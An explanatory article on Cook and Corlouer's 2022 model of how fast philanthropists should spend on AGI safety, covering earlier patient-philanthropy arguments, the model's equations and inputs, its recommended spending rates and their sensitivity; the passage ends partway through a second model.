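# When to spend money on AGI safety: the Cook and Corlouer model

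## What question does the model answer, and what had been said before?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. A few philanthropists plan to spend large sums on making its arrival go well, either by funding safety research or by gaining some influence over how companies and governments develop it. They have to decide whether to spend now, which helps even if AGI comes soon, or to invest the money and fund more work later, at the risk that AGI arrives first. Donors to every cause face some version of this choice, but these donors also face a deadline whose date is unknown.

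In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tentatively concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital a year on AI risk, and in some cases up to 35%. They estimated the actual rate at 3% at most. Tristan Cook was at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works to prevent the worst outcomes of advanced AI. Guillaume Corlouer had started the project on a summer fellowship in 2021. They published their post on 24 October 2022 with a public notebook, a page of runnable code where anyone can enter their own assumptions and get a spending schedule.

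### Interest, diminishing returns, discounting and timelines

A funder who waits to spend earns interest. At 5% a year above inflation, $1m grows to about $1.6m in ten years and $4.3m in thirty, so the gain depends heavily on how long the funder can wait.

Diminishing returns are a reason to spread spending out. Cook and Corlouer guess that a funder who doubles one year's research budget gets only 1.23 times as much new research that year. If $10m buys one unit of research, $10m in each of two years buys two units, while $20m in a single year buys 1.23. This counts equally against spending everything at once and saving everything for a final rush.

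Discounting means counting a later success for less than an earlier one. Cook and Corlouer discount because some other catastrophe might come first and make the safety work useless. At the rate they chose, 2% a year, AGI going well in 2100 is worth 21% as much as AGI going well today.

A person's AGI timelines are their probabilities for the year AGI arrives. In early October 2022, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 75% by 2072. People often quote only the median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%, as shorthand for the whole distribution.

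### The case for patience

Before 2022, most theoretical work on timing favoured saving. Its best-known advocate was Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, who explained his reasons at length in a podcast interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). His case depends heavily on compound interest, which at 5% a year turns $1,000 into more than $125,000 in a century.

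Doing good also gets more expensive as the world grows richer, but Trammell argued that interest normally exceeds that rise because most people are impatient. Suppose investors will give up a dollar today only for $1.06 next year, and helping someone will cost 4% more next year than now. The remaining 2% or so is what investors demand for waiting. A donor who cares as much about next year's beneficiaries as about this year's can collect that 2% every year, and it compounds. Trammell added that later donors will know more about what works, and that the moment when money can do the most good probably lies in the future, because there is so much more future than present.

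Trammell also offered a rule of thumb for how fast to spend. If each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good, and the present is no more or less important than usual, then patient donors as a group should spend a share of their assets each year equal to their discount rate. Trammell's discount rate is the sum of the yearly chances that humanity dies out, that someone seizes the money, and that the fund drifts from its purpose. If those chances add up to 1%, the donors should spend 1% of their assets a year. He gave about a one in three chance that within five years he would think he should have recommended saving less.

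The idea soon had its own fund. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that the Patient Philanthropy Fund had started with $1m from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and that Trammell sat on its management committee. Its organisers hoped to reach $100m.

*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) analyses what happens when donors with different discount rates fund the same cause. In the simplest settings, the more patient donors, those with lower discount rates, spend nothing early on, and the less patient ones spend nothing later. So a patient donor among impatient ones may be right to save every dollar, even when the group as a whole is spending too slowly by another member's standards. Cook and Corlouer avoid this problem by imagining a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk. Their percentages describe that whole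 pool, so an individual donor can't simply copy them.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, gave less weight to interest. In *When should an effective altruist donate?* (2019), he pointed out that thirty years at 7% multiplies a donation by only about 7.5, whereas choosing a better thing to fund can multiply its effect by tens or hundreds. He thought it matters more whether opportunities are getting better or worse and how fast donors are learning. Some considerations favour giving now. For instance, if the money held by donors with similar aims is going to grow quickly, later donors will find the best projects already funded.

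MacAskill found, however, that waiting can be better than giving at once even when opportunities are getting worse on average. In his example, a donor could fund a project worth 1 today. Each year there is a 10% chance that a project worth 2 appears, and if it doesn't, the best available project loses a fifth of its value. After seven years, the chance that the better project has appeared is 52%, so the plan of waiting for it, which he called "watch then pounce", is worth 0.52 × 2 = 1.04, slightly more than giving at once. The plan is worth more the longer the donor can wait.

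The example depends on that last condition. If there is also a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives and closes the window, the probability that the good project turns up in time levels off at about 50%. Waiting is then worth about 1, however long the donor is prepared to wait, so it no longer has an advantage.

When interviewers asked Trammell about AI, he agreed that anyone who expects transformative AI soon has an important but brief opportunity to spend, and should take it. If it is more than a decade or so away, he thought the answer became ambiguous again. The case for patience in AI safety therefore depended on timelines from the start, and the general argument doesn't show how short they must be for spending now to be better than waiting. The more recent restatement *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* concedes that there is no simple model of how the cost of reducing existential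 risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final) changes over time.

### Which work should come early

Funders can keep money in an index fund and spend it later, which researchers can't do with their time. Some of what money buys also takes years to become useful. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it.

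Toby Ord, also a philosopher at Oxford, starts with a reason for delay unrelated to interest. People can see what a danger requires more clearly when it is closer, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may find out afterwards that a different part of the problem was critical, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

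But Ord also described several kinds of work that are worth more when done early. Correcting a wrong course early matters because work done before the correction is wasted. Training early gives a skill more years of use. Recruiting can have the largest effect, since an hour of early movement-building could produce a hundred hours of work later. The last kind involves what Ord calls serial depth. If safety research has to go through a long series of stages, as a skyscraper has to be built floor by floor, then someone has to begin the early stages well ahead of time, whatever the budget at the end. He was least sure about this effect, and noted that examples from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most.

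Ord advised favouring setting direction, training and growth for the following decade, and leaving most direct research for later. Funders would still spend money now under this advice, because recruiting and training cost money, but Ord regarded that spending as an investment, potentially a much better one than shares. Trammell made a similar exception for careful movement building. Ord was also writing with median estimates of 2040 to 2050 in mind, which left 25 to 35 years for growth to produce returns and for the situation to become clearer. With ten years left, an early recruit has much less time to repay the investment, and research that takes many successive steps may already be late.

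### Dickens puts AGI timelines into a model

MacAskill had produced a scoring sheet and hoped someone would build a quantitative model. Dickens (2021) built one for AI in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, fourteen months before Cook and Corlouer.

Michael Dickens modeled all AI safety donors as one body with a fixed pot of capital. Once a decade, they decide how much to spend on research and invest the rest. They are uncertain when AGI will arrive and how much research it will take to make it safe. If they have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, humanity survives and they can enjoy their remaining capital, with each doubling of it adding the same amount of value. Otherwise, everyone dies and the remaining capital is worth nothing. Dickens used a computer to search for the spending schedule with the highest expected value.

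| Median date of AGI | Best spending schedule in Dickens's model |
|---|---|
| About 10 years away | 5% a year for the first decade, then 1–2% if AGI has not arrived |
| Around 2050 | A peak of about 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Dickens found that shorter timelines do mean faster spending, which was the one thing he had set out to check. His verdict on whether they should was "Yes. Maybe. If this model is correct. Which it's not." He also remarked that even on an aggressive timeline the best spending rate never went above 5%. Cook and Corlouer's headline range starts at 5%.

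Part of the gap may come from Dickens's assumption that money left over after AGI has value. In an earlier draft he gave it no value and only minimised the chance of extinction. The donor in that version spent a much larger share of the money each decade, and under some conditions at some point spent everything that remained, usually in or just before the decade of greatest risk. If leftover money has value, each dollar spent on safety has a cost even when things go well, so a donor will accept a slightly higher chance of disaster in exchange for a larger fortune afterwards. Without that value, the only reason to save a dollar is that it might buy more safety later. Dickens dropped the draft because he thought it trivialised the question, since a donor should obviously spend a lot on safety if money can buy nothing else.

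A reader, William Kiely, objected that the draft had been right. He argued that if friendly AGI leads to an astronomically good future, how much money some donors have left when it arrives hardly matters compared with the chance of reaching that future. Dickens replied that he had no well-formed view of the world after AGI, and that he had kept the new version because it showed that timelines matter even when money has other uses.

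In effect, Cook and Corlouer took Kiely's side on this. Their funder maximises the discounted probability that AGI goes well and places no value on money left over afterwards, which they list among the model's limitations. This seems the more natural choice for a funder who cares only about AI risk, but it raises the recommended spending rate, so a foundation with other causes to support afterwards should expect a lower one. It is hard to tell how much lower by comparing the model with Dickens's, because the two also differ in how fast capital grows and how research turns into safety.

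### How fast were funders spending in 2022?

Judging whether current spending is too slow requires an estimate of the current rate. Trammell's rough guess in 2020 was that effective altruists were giving away about 5% of their assets a year, and he thought that a little high. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), the careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed around $46bn to the movement and were giving about $420m a year, or roughly 1%. The capital had been growing by about 37% a year since 2015, with much of the growth in 2020 and 2021, so giving had to rise quickly just to remain the same share of it.

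Those figures cover every cause. Cook and Corlouer estimated the spending rates for AI alone in a footnote. Open Philanthropy, the main funder in the field, spent $80m on AI risk in 2021 and had about $17.8bn committed to all its causes. Cook and Corlouer assumed that at least a sixth of this, just under $3bn, was for AI risk, which gives a spending rate of at most 2.7% (the footnote prints 2.6%). The FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, had granted about $31m for work on AI risk since it began. They assumed that at least a tenth of $16.6bn was for AI, which gives 1.9%. For the small group of funders concerned with AI causing suffering on a vast scale, they put the rate at around 3%, without showing the working. Their figure of "at most 3%" comes from these three estimates.

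The numerators come from grant records, but both denominators are guesses, because the shares of a sixth and a tenth are assumptions about what the two funders would eventually choose to do. If the true share is smaller, the spending rate is higher. Cook and Corlouer's post contains two different totals for Open Philanthropy's past spending on AI, $157m and $243.5m, out of about $1.5bn for all causes. The larger total is close to a sixth, which supports their figure, but the smaller is nearer a tenth. Using a tenth of $17.8bn would put Open Philanthropy's spending rate at about 4.5%, not far below the 5% at which their recommendations start.

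The uncertainty looks even wider for the pool as a whole. Cook and Corlouer used $4bn as the capital committed to AI safety, with a 90% confidence interval from $1bn to $15bn. If the two funders' $111m is treated as one year's spending, it is 2.8% of $4bn, 11% of $1bn and 0.7% of $15bn. These rates can't all be compared with the same recommendation, because in the model a poorer funder should also spend a smaller share of its capital.

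Dickens, whose central case peaked at about 3%, also suspected that funders were too slow. In the discussion under his essay, he said it was more likely than not that donors focused on the long-term future should spend faster than they were. But he expected their spending to rise a good deal anyway, as organisations found ways to use more money and donors' assets became easier to sell. He was relying on an estimate that about half of the movement's capital was too illiquid to spend.

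## How does the model turn a spending schedule into a chance of success?

Cook and Corlouer's model is a chain of six equations. The funder chooses how much to spend on research and on influence in each future year. The equations use those choices to calculate how much money is left at each point in time, how much research and influence have built up, and the chance that AGI would go well if it arrived then. A prime after a letter, as in M′, means that quantity's yearly rate of change.

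### Money, research and influence

`M′ = r·M − x_R − x_I`

M is the funder's capital, r is its growth rate, and x_R and x_I are yearly spending on research and influence. Cook and Corlouer started r at 20% because the effective altruism movement's money had grown at about that rate since 2015. They let r fall towards 8.5%, their figure for the historical return on shares in large American companies. After ten years, r is just under 10%.

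Much of that 20% came from new donors, not investment returns. But the equation makes all growth proportional to the capital the funder still holds, so in the model, spending a dollar today also reduces future donations. This makes waiting look better than it is. Cook and Corlouer tried adding a separate inflow from new donors and doubted it would change their recommendations much.

`R′ = x_R^η_R · R^α_R + λ_R·R`

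R is the stock of research, which includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI systems that the community could deploy. Its units are arbitrary. The exponent η_R sets how quickly returns diminish. Cook and Corlouer set it at 0.3, which gives their factor of 1.23 for a doubled budget (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23).

The exponent α_R describes how the existing stock of research affects the price of adding more. Research gets cheaper (α_R above zero) if early work splits the problem into parts that many people can tackle at once, and more expensive (α_R below zero) if newcomers have more to learn before they can contribute. Cook and Corlouer couldn't tell which effect was larger, so they set α_R to zero. λ_R is negative because old research becomes less relevant.

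Diminishing returns apply to each year's spending separately, so the first dollars of any year buy research very cheaply. The best schedule therefore includes some spending in every year when more research would help. In Dickens's model, by contrast, the best schedule was to spend nothing for 50 years when AGI was a century away.

Suppose a funder has $400m. With money counted in millions of dollars, spending it all in one year buys 400^0.3 = 6.0 units of research, while spending $200m in each of two years buys 9.8, or 62% more. If the funder instead waits a year while the money grows 20% to $480m, then spends it all, it buys 6.4 units, only about 6% more than spending everything right away.

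That comparison understates the importance of interest because it moves the whole budget. If the two years have equal budgets, a dollar moved from the first year to the second buys 20% more research. With 20% growth, the best plan is to spend about $192m now and $249m next year.

`I′ = x_I^η_I · I^α_I · c(t) + λ_I·I`

I is the stock of influence over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal connections or legislation. Cook and Corlouer assumed that returns to spending on influence diminish faster than returns to spending on research (η_I = 0.2). They pointed out that influence spending ranges from about $100,000 a year for one community builder to about $100m for a stake in an AI company. They also assumed that having influence makes it cheaper to gain more, because people who are already trusted win further trust more easily.

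The extra factor c(t) is the influence that a given amount of spending buys, compared with 2015. It falls as other groups compete to influence AI developers and as the number of developers grows. Cook and Corlouer put it at 0.9 in 2017 and 0.6 in 2022, and assumed it would eventually fall to 0.02, making influence 50 times as expensive as in 2015. Influence also fades quickly, because a company that listens to the funder may fall behind its rivals. The post prints the last term with a minus sign, but λ_I is already negative, so the minus sign would make influence grow by itself.

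### Preparedness and the chance of success

`S = (γ·R^ρ + (1 − γ)·I^ρ)^(1/ρ)`

Preparedness, S, combines research and influence using what economists call a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The share γ is the weight on research, and ρ determines how well research and influence can replace each other. If ρ is 1, preparedness is their weighted average. If ρ is very negative, preparedness depends almost entirely on whichever is scarcer.

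Cook chose 0.3 because he thought that the problem was mainly technical but that nobody could solve it in practice without influencing AI developers. At that value, 10 units each of research and influence give a preparedness of 10, while 20 units of research and no influence give 3.6.

`Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−l·(S − S₀)))`

Q is the probability that AGI goes well if it arrives at that moment. Q follows the S-shaped success curve, rising slowly at first, fastest where it passes 50% (at S = S₀), and then leveling off. The constant l sets how steep the curve is. The copy of the post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website omits the "1 /", which would make every probability greater than 1.

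Users set the curve by entering its steepness and the chance of success if AGI arrived this year. Cook and Corlouer used three versions, which they called easy, medium and hard. The last two columns below are illustrations calculated from their inputs. In the medium case, preparedness has to rise by ln(9)/0.1, or about 22 units, for the chance of success to go from 10% to 50%.

| Difficulty | Chance of success if AGI arrived in 2022 | Steepness l | Rise in preparedness needed to reach 50% | Gain from one extra unit in 2022 |
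|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 0.2 | 5.5 units | 3.8 percentage points |
| Medium | 10% | 0.1 | 22 units | 0.9 points |
| Hard | 4% | 0.05 | 64 units | 0.2 points |

Cook and Corlouer guessed that funders had spent $198m on research since 2005 and $167m on influence since 2015. Putting those sums through the equations gives very roughly 26 units of research and 7 of influence in 2022, and so a preparedness of about 17. On that estimate, preparedness would have to be a third higher to reach a 50% chance of success in the easy case, more than twice as high in the medium case, and almost five times as high in the hard case.

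Each extra unit of preparedness adds more to the chance of success than the last, until that chance reaches 50%. In the hard case, an extra unit adds about six times as much at that point as in 2022. A rich funder therefore has a reason to spend quickly to get near that point, while a poorer one may do better to save until it can get there.

Some people think AGI is certain to go well in some possible worlds, or badly in others, whatever funders do. Cook and Corlouer tell them to enter numbers only for the worlds where effort matters. Someone who gives a 20% chance to certain success and 30% to certain failure has an overall chance of success of 0.2 + 0.5Q, where Q is the model's chance of success in the remaining worlds. The schedule that maximizes Q also maximizes this overall chance, but its advantage over a worse schedule is half the difference in Q that the model reports.

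`U = ∫ Q(t)·p(t)·exp(−d·t) dt`

The funder tries to maximise U, which Cook (2022) calls the discount-adjusted probability of success in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*. For each future moment, the formula multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then, p(t), by the chance that it goes well and by a discount for delay. U is the sum of these products.

To set p(t), users enter two points, such as a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and 50% by 2030, and the notebook fits a log-normal curve through them. The curve starts at zero, so even these short timelines give only about a 2% chance of AGI in the first two years. In the model, the funder's influence makes AGI safer but can't change p(t), so it never delays AGI.

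### Where the numbers come from

| Input | Main guess | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Capital in 2022 | $4,000m | $1,000m to $15,000m |
| Growth of capital at first | 20% a year | 5% to 40% |
| Growth of capital eventually | 8.5% a year | 3% to 15% |
| Discount rate, d | 2% a year | 0.5% to 5% |
| Diminishing returns to research, η_R | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 |
| Diminishing returns to influence, η_I | 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
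| Effect of existing research on its price, α_R | 0 | −1.5 to 1 |
| Effect of existing influence on its price, α_I | 0.3 | −0.75 to 1 |
| Yearly change in old research, λ_R | −0.03 | −0.2 to −0.01 |
| Half-life of influence | 2.8 years | about 0.2 to 4.6 years |
| Weight on research, γ | 0.6 | none given |
| Substitutability, ρ | 0.3 | none given |

These are Cook's guesses, and Corlouer did not necessarily endorse them. Cook wrote, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more."

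Some of his inputs are inconsistent. To choose λ_R, he guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on 2022's language models would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. He then spread the loss over 38 years instead of the 28 between 2022 and 2050. At −0.03 a year, 43% of the research would still be useful in 2050, which is above his upper limit of 30%. His list of inputs also gives a steepness of 0.15 for a 10% starting chance of success, while the medium case in the results uses 0.1. Reaching a 50% chance takes about 15 more units of preparedness with a steepness of 0.15, compared with 22 at 0.1.

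The ranges for diminishing returns probably matter more than either slip. Doubling a year's research budget buys 7% more research if η_R is 0.1 and 52% more if it is 0.6. Cook suggested estimating the exponent from data, such as citations or readers' scores for posts on an alignment research forum, but he relied on judgement.

### Finding the best schedule

Cook and Corlouer search for the best schedule with optimal control theory, the mathematics of choosing a whole path over time. The method gives each stock a value at every moment, written v_M, v_R and v_I. Each value is the amount by which U would rise if the funder had one more unit of money, research or influence at that moment. The equations then combine into a single expression, the Hamiltonian:

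`H = Q·p·exp(−d·t) + v_M·M′ + v_R·R′ + v_I·I′`

At every moment on the best schedule, a dollar must be worth the same whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. In symbols, ∂H/∂x_R and ∂H/∂x_I are both zero. The value of money changes over time according to v_M′ = −∂H/∂M, and the values of research and influence follow matching equations. The post leaves out the minus signs in these equations. At the final date, the funder has no money left, and further research or influence is worth nothing.

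In the simplest case, the stock of research doesn't affect its own price or lose its usefulness (α_R = λ_R = 0), and there is no warning before AGI. These conditions then give the growth rate of research spending:

`x_R′ / x_R = (r + v_R′/v_R) / (1 − η_R)`

The value of research, v_R, falls over time because research bought later can help in fewer of the years in which AGI might arrive. Dollar spending rises while money grows faster than v_R falls, and shrinks once v_R falls faster. If money grows by 10% a year and v_R falls by 5%, spending grows by about 7% a year. If v_R falls by 17% instead, spending shrinks by 10% a year.

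Some further simplification turns this into a spending rate. Suppose that AGI has the same chance h of arriving in each year if it hasn't arrived already, that the chance of success rises in a straight line with research, and that there is no final date. Then v_R falls at the rate h + d, and the funder should always spend the same share of capital:

`x_R / M = (h + d − η_R·r) / (1 − η_R)`

With 8.5% growth and Cook's other guesses, a median wait of eight years for AGI gives a spending rate of about 12% a year, and a median of 18 years gives about 5%. As η_R approaches zero, the spending rate approaches h + d, which is Trammell's rule of thumb with the arrival of AGI added to the yearly risks. So for a single funder, the disagreement between patience and urgency is largely about the size of h. These figures are only an illustration, since Cook and Corlouer's S-shaped curve and their treatment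 of influence can change the answer a lot.

The full model has no such formula. The funder knows the starting stocks of money, research and influence, but the equations fix the values of research and influence only at the final date. Cook and Corlouer therefore use a standard Python routine, solve_bvp, which guesses the whole path and then adjusts it until the conditions hold at both ends.

A schedule can meet all these conditions without being the best one. Because the success curve is S-shaped, a plan that spends quickly to reach the steep part and a plan that saves first to reach it later may each be better than any slightly different plan. Cook and Corlouer run further searches to avoid settling on a poor solution, but they warn that these don't always find the best schedule. If the searches miss it, the reported gain from changing schedules is too small, and the recommended spending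 rate could be too high or too low.

### The fire alarm and the unit of money

Users can add a fire alarm, a short period before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming. During this period, the funder spends a fraction of its remaining capital at a constant rate, and the extra research and influence count towards preparedness when AGI arrives. Saved money contributes to success directly only when the model includes a fire alarm. With this option, p(t) becomes the probability that the alarm goes off at time t.

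Cook and Corlouer guessed that the alarm would last half a year. They reached this figure by asking how far a less cautious company would lag behind a leading one that was holding back AGI for safety reasons. They assumed that funders could spend only 10% of their money in that time, because their capital might be hard to sell quickly and they might suspect a false alarm.

They also expected money to achieve much less than before. Perhaps only a few researchers, possibly inside the leading company, would have the information and tools to do useful work. So they lowered the exponent on research spending from 0.3 to 0.05 and the exponent on influence spending from 0.2 to 0.1.

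Trammell pointed out in a comment on the post that this makes the value of spending after the alarm depend on the unit of money. For example, if research spending is $500m a year and is measured in millions, it yields 500^0.3 = 6.5 before the alarm and 500^0.05 = 1.4 after it, about a fifth as much. If the same spending is measured in billions, it yields 0.5^0.3 = 0.81 before the alarm and 0.5^0.05 = 0.97 after it, which is 19% more.

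Research and influence also have different exponents, but they are separate stocks with arbitrary units, so a user can offset a change in the unit of money by adjusting γ and the success curve. This adjustment doesn't work for research bought before and after the alarm, because it all goes into a single stock. Trammell thought a model of roughly this kind was on the right track for someone who controls the whole budget, but that this one had mistakes large enough to make its quantitative conclusions unreliable.

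Cook replied that the mistake doesn't affect the main results because they assume no spending after an alarm. He added that the model avoids the reversal because it counts money in millions of dollars and starts with thousands of millions. That is true, but the size of the penalty is still arbitrary because it depends on the unit. If the model counted in thousands of dollars, the same spending would buy only about 4% as much after the alarm as before it.

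He proposed keeping the same exponent throughout and multiplying the returns after the alarm by a constant k. Spending would then be k times as productive after the alarm, whatever the unit, as long as α also stayed the same. In a later comment, he called the original version "subtly problematic" and said he had not computed corrected results.

Cook also conceded that the main results probably recommend spending too fast before an alarm if there will be many good ways to spend money after it. The post had reported the opposite, that an alarm raises early spending, but he and Corlouer got that result using the exponents Trammell objected to.

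## What spending rates does it recommend, and how firm are they?

Cook and Corlouer ran the model for nine combinations of difficulty and AGI timelines, leaving the other inputs at Cook's main guesses. The table shows the average share of its capital that the funder spends per year from 2022 to 2030 under the best schedule they found. It also compares each schedule with their stand-in for current practice, the 4% baseline, in which the funder spends 2% of its capital a year on research and 2% on influence indefinitely.

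| Difficulty | Median AGI in 2030 | Median AGI in 2040 | Median AGI in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% a year; 37.6% better than baseline | 18% a year; 18.4% better | 15% a year; 11.8% better |
| Medium | 30% a year; 39.3% better | 12% a year; 14.9% better | 10% a year; 12.0% better |
| Hard | 35% a year; 12.3% better | 8% a year; 5.85% better | 5% a year; 1.55% better |

"Better" here means a higher U, which is the discounted probability of success. The gains are relative, so if U is about 0.3, as it is with Cook's standard inputs, a 14.9% gain is only about four percentage points.

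The lowest spending rates are the least certain. Elsewhere in the post, the rate for the hard 2040 case is 6% instead of 8%, and the rate for the hard 2050 case is 6.5% in one place and 9% in another. The headline figure of "at least 5%" comes from the low-rate part of the table, where following the best schedule also gains the least.

Cook and Corlouer's published summaries also give different ranges for the gain over a projection of current spending. The range is 15% to 50% on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website and 5% to 35% on LessWrong, a discussion site. Both versions contain the same table, in which six of the nine gains are below 15% and none reaches 40%, so the lower range is the better summary.

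The gains in the table are lower bounds within the model, because the search may have missed better schedules and the calculation counted successes after 2100 for the baseline but not for the best schedule. Cook and Corlouer also thought funders were really spending at most 3%, slightly less than the baseline rate.

A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median AGI date is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped success curve probably explains this. When the problem is hard, the first few units of extra preparedness achieve very little. If AGI is likely by 2030, the funder therefore has to spend heavily to make much difference in time. If AGI is more likely in the 2040s, the funder can let its money grow and spend it later. When the problem is easy, it takes less preparedness to reach the steep part of the curve, so early spending is useful under any of the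 timelines.

On Cook's assumptions, capital grows by about 14% a year on average until 2030, so a funder spending 12% a year in the medium 2040 case would end the decade slightly richer than it began. A funder in the hard 2030 case would have roughly a fifth of its capital left.

For the same reason, Cook and Corlouer's default strategy, which is to spend exactly what the capital earns, spends much faster than any funder did in 2022. They found that the best schedule was generally 5% to 15% better than the default, and the full 15% better in the hard 2030 case. In that case, the best schedule is only 12.3% better than the 4% baseline, so the default must do slightly worse than the baseline, even though the best rate is 35%.

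This may be another effect of the success curve. The default keeps capital at $4bn, so yearly spending falls from $800m towards $340m. Under the baseline, spending starts at $160m but overtakes the default after about ten years because the capital keeps growing. If both figures are right, a funder facing a hard problem and short timelines could spend substantially faster and still gain nothing because the increase was too small.

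### What changes the recommended rate

A higher discount rate makes early spending more attractive, because later successes count for less. Cook and Corlouer tried rates of 0.5%, 2% and 5%. In the simplified version of the model, where the yearly chance of AGI is constant, each extra percentage point of discount adds about 1.4 percentage points to the best spending rate.

Cook and Corlouer suggest users can also raise the discount rate to allow for the chance that outsiders, such as academics, solve the problem first. They consider the omission of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially for people with long timelines. Leaving outsiders out is harmless if they do very little, but the funder's schedule hardly matters if they do most of the work.

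In the full model, slower growth of capital lowers the best spending rate, though the rate remains above current practice. This is surprising, because slower growth makes saving less rewarding. In the simplified version, cutting growth from 8.5% to 5% raises the best rate by 1.5 percentage points. Cook and Corlouer don't explain the difference. A plausible reason is that slower growth leaves a funder poorer over the whole period, and in the full model poorer funders should spend a smaller share of their money.

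The effect of starting capital is large. Cook and Corlouer report these values of U:

| Capital in 2022 | U under the best schedule |
|---|---|
| $4m | 0.031 |
| $400m | 0.092 |
| $2bn | 0.219 |
| $4bn (main guess) | 0.317 |
| $4.4bn | 0.332 |
| $6bn | 0.386 |
| $40bn | 0.668 |

Even a funder with almost no money has some chance of success, since past work still helps and AGI might go well anyway. The best spending schedule is much faster with $40bn than with $400m, so the rates in the nine cases apply only to a pool of about $4bn.

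Better timing raises U by roughly four percentage points in the medium 2040 case. Based on the table of capital, achieving the same gain with extra capital alone would take a little over $1bn.

Cook and Corlouer also found that the funder should spend faster if returns diminish less steeply, because a large budget in a single year then wastes less. They tried research exponents of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.45. Doubling a year's budget buys 11% more research at the lowest exponent and 37% more at the highest. They call the finding that faster spending is better unsurprising, but it may not hold for every set of timelines, because a funder also loses less by saving up for one large effort later when returns diminish less steeply. In the simplified version with 8.5% growth, increasing the exponent from 0.3 to 0.45 raises the best spending rate from 11.6% to 12.4% if the median wait for AGI is eight years,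 but lowers it from 4.7% to 3.7% if the median wait is 18 years.

The best schedule also speeds up if existing research makes further research cheaper, which makes sense because early work then helps everything that follows. But it speeds up if existing research makes further research more expensive too, which Cook and Corlouer couldn't explain and left for later work.

In all nine cases the funder divides its money about equally between research and influence. After 2030 spending on influence falls faster than spending on research, probably because competition makes influence expensive. If research is a poor substitute for influence, the funder has to spend quickly now to build up influence, which it has less of than research. If the two are perfect substitutes, nearly all the money should go to research, which keeps its value longer and has returns that diminish less steeply.

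With a fire alarm, U rises by 36% if funders can spend 10% of their money over six months, and by 56% if they can spend 20% over a year. These percentages depend on the exponents that Trammell criticised, so they aren't reliable. Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should learn to recognise when AGI is close and have a plan for what to do then, which seems sensible whatever the exact numbers. An alarm also raised early spending in their results, and they guessed that this was because it is like having more money at the start.

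### When to bet on a long or a short wait

A funder who expects AGI soon might still save, reasoning that it can do little about an early AGI and should prepare for a late one. Cook and Corlouer call this a wager on long timelines, and it is only occasionally the best strategy in their model. For it to be best, the chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply once preparedness reaches a level the funder can attain within a few decades. The discount rate must also be low, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

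Cook and Corlouer's example has a median AGI arrival date of 2030, a discount rate of 0.5% and a 0.1% chance of success if AGI came in 2022. Preparedness would have to rise by about 69 units for the chance of success to reach 50%. Saving makes sense because the funder can do almost nothing in the first few years and a great deal later. If preparedness couldn't reach the steep part of the success curve this century, the funder would have nothing to save for and should spend more steadily.

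The opposite bet is to spend quickly now despite long timelines. This can be right when research is a poor substitute for influence and influence will soon become expensive, for instance because governments and large companies start competing for it. The funder buys influence while it is affordable, even though influence bought now helps mainly if AGI comes early. Cook and Corlouer found such a case with medium difficulty and a median AGI date of 2050. They wanted more people to investigate this bet because the opportunity is temporary, and thought the best time for it might already have passed.

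They say rapid fading of influence can have the same effect. The reason is harder to see, since influence bought now would be gone by the 2040s. Perhaps the funder can't afford to keep replacing it for decades and does better to concentrate spending in the years when influence is cheap.

### A check with uncertain inputs

Each of the nine cases treats Cook's guesses as known. On 29 November 2022, Cook added a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random inputs and tests how well a spending plan does across the draws. A conversation with David Field and a comment from Vasco Grilo prompted it. Nearly every input could vary, and the growth rate could turn negative, so the funder could lose money.

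The best constant spending rate was 4% to 6% of capital per year. When the rate could change in 2030, the best plan spent about 8% per year until then and about 6% per year afterwards.

These rates are much closer to the 4% baseline than the headline range of 5% to 35% suggests. Like the baseline, the constant plans split spending equally between research and influence, so the baseline is at the lower edge of the best range. Cook still concluded that funders were spending too slowly. If they were actually spending 3%, this result supports an increase to about 5%, a far smaller change than in most of the nine cases.

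Part of the difference arises because the rate is held constant. A funder who spent 30% every year would soon have little left, so no constant rate can match a schedule that starts high and then falls. The two-stage plan is a fairer comparison, but its 8% rate before 2030 is still lower than the rate in seven of the nine cases.

The simulation also includes spending after a fire alarm, which makes saved money more useful, and Cook expected higher spending rates if this were left out. In the simulation, he gave spending after the alarm the same returns as spending before it. This should avoid the problem with units of money, so the simulation is better evidence on that point than the main results. Its main weakness is that it used few samples. Cook called the results preliminary and said that a version with four spending periods shouldn't be taken too seriously.

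### A second model, of capacity instead of money

Cook and Corlouer say a second model also supports their finding of a higher spending rate. In this model, the community has a growing stock of capacity, K, which includes money, people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. The community can "crunch", as they call it, by using up capacity at a rate x to produce direct work, C, which helps immediately but soon loses its value. For example, asking a policymaker for a favour uses up trust.

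`K′ = r·K − x`

`C′ = x^η · c(t) + λ_C·C`

`Q = 1 / (1 + exp(−κ·(C + f·K − σ)))`

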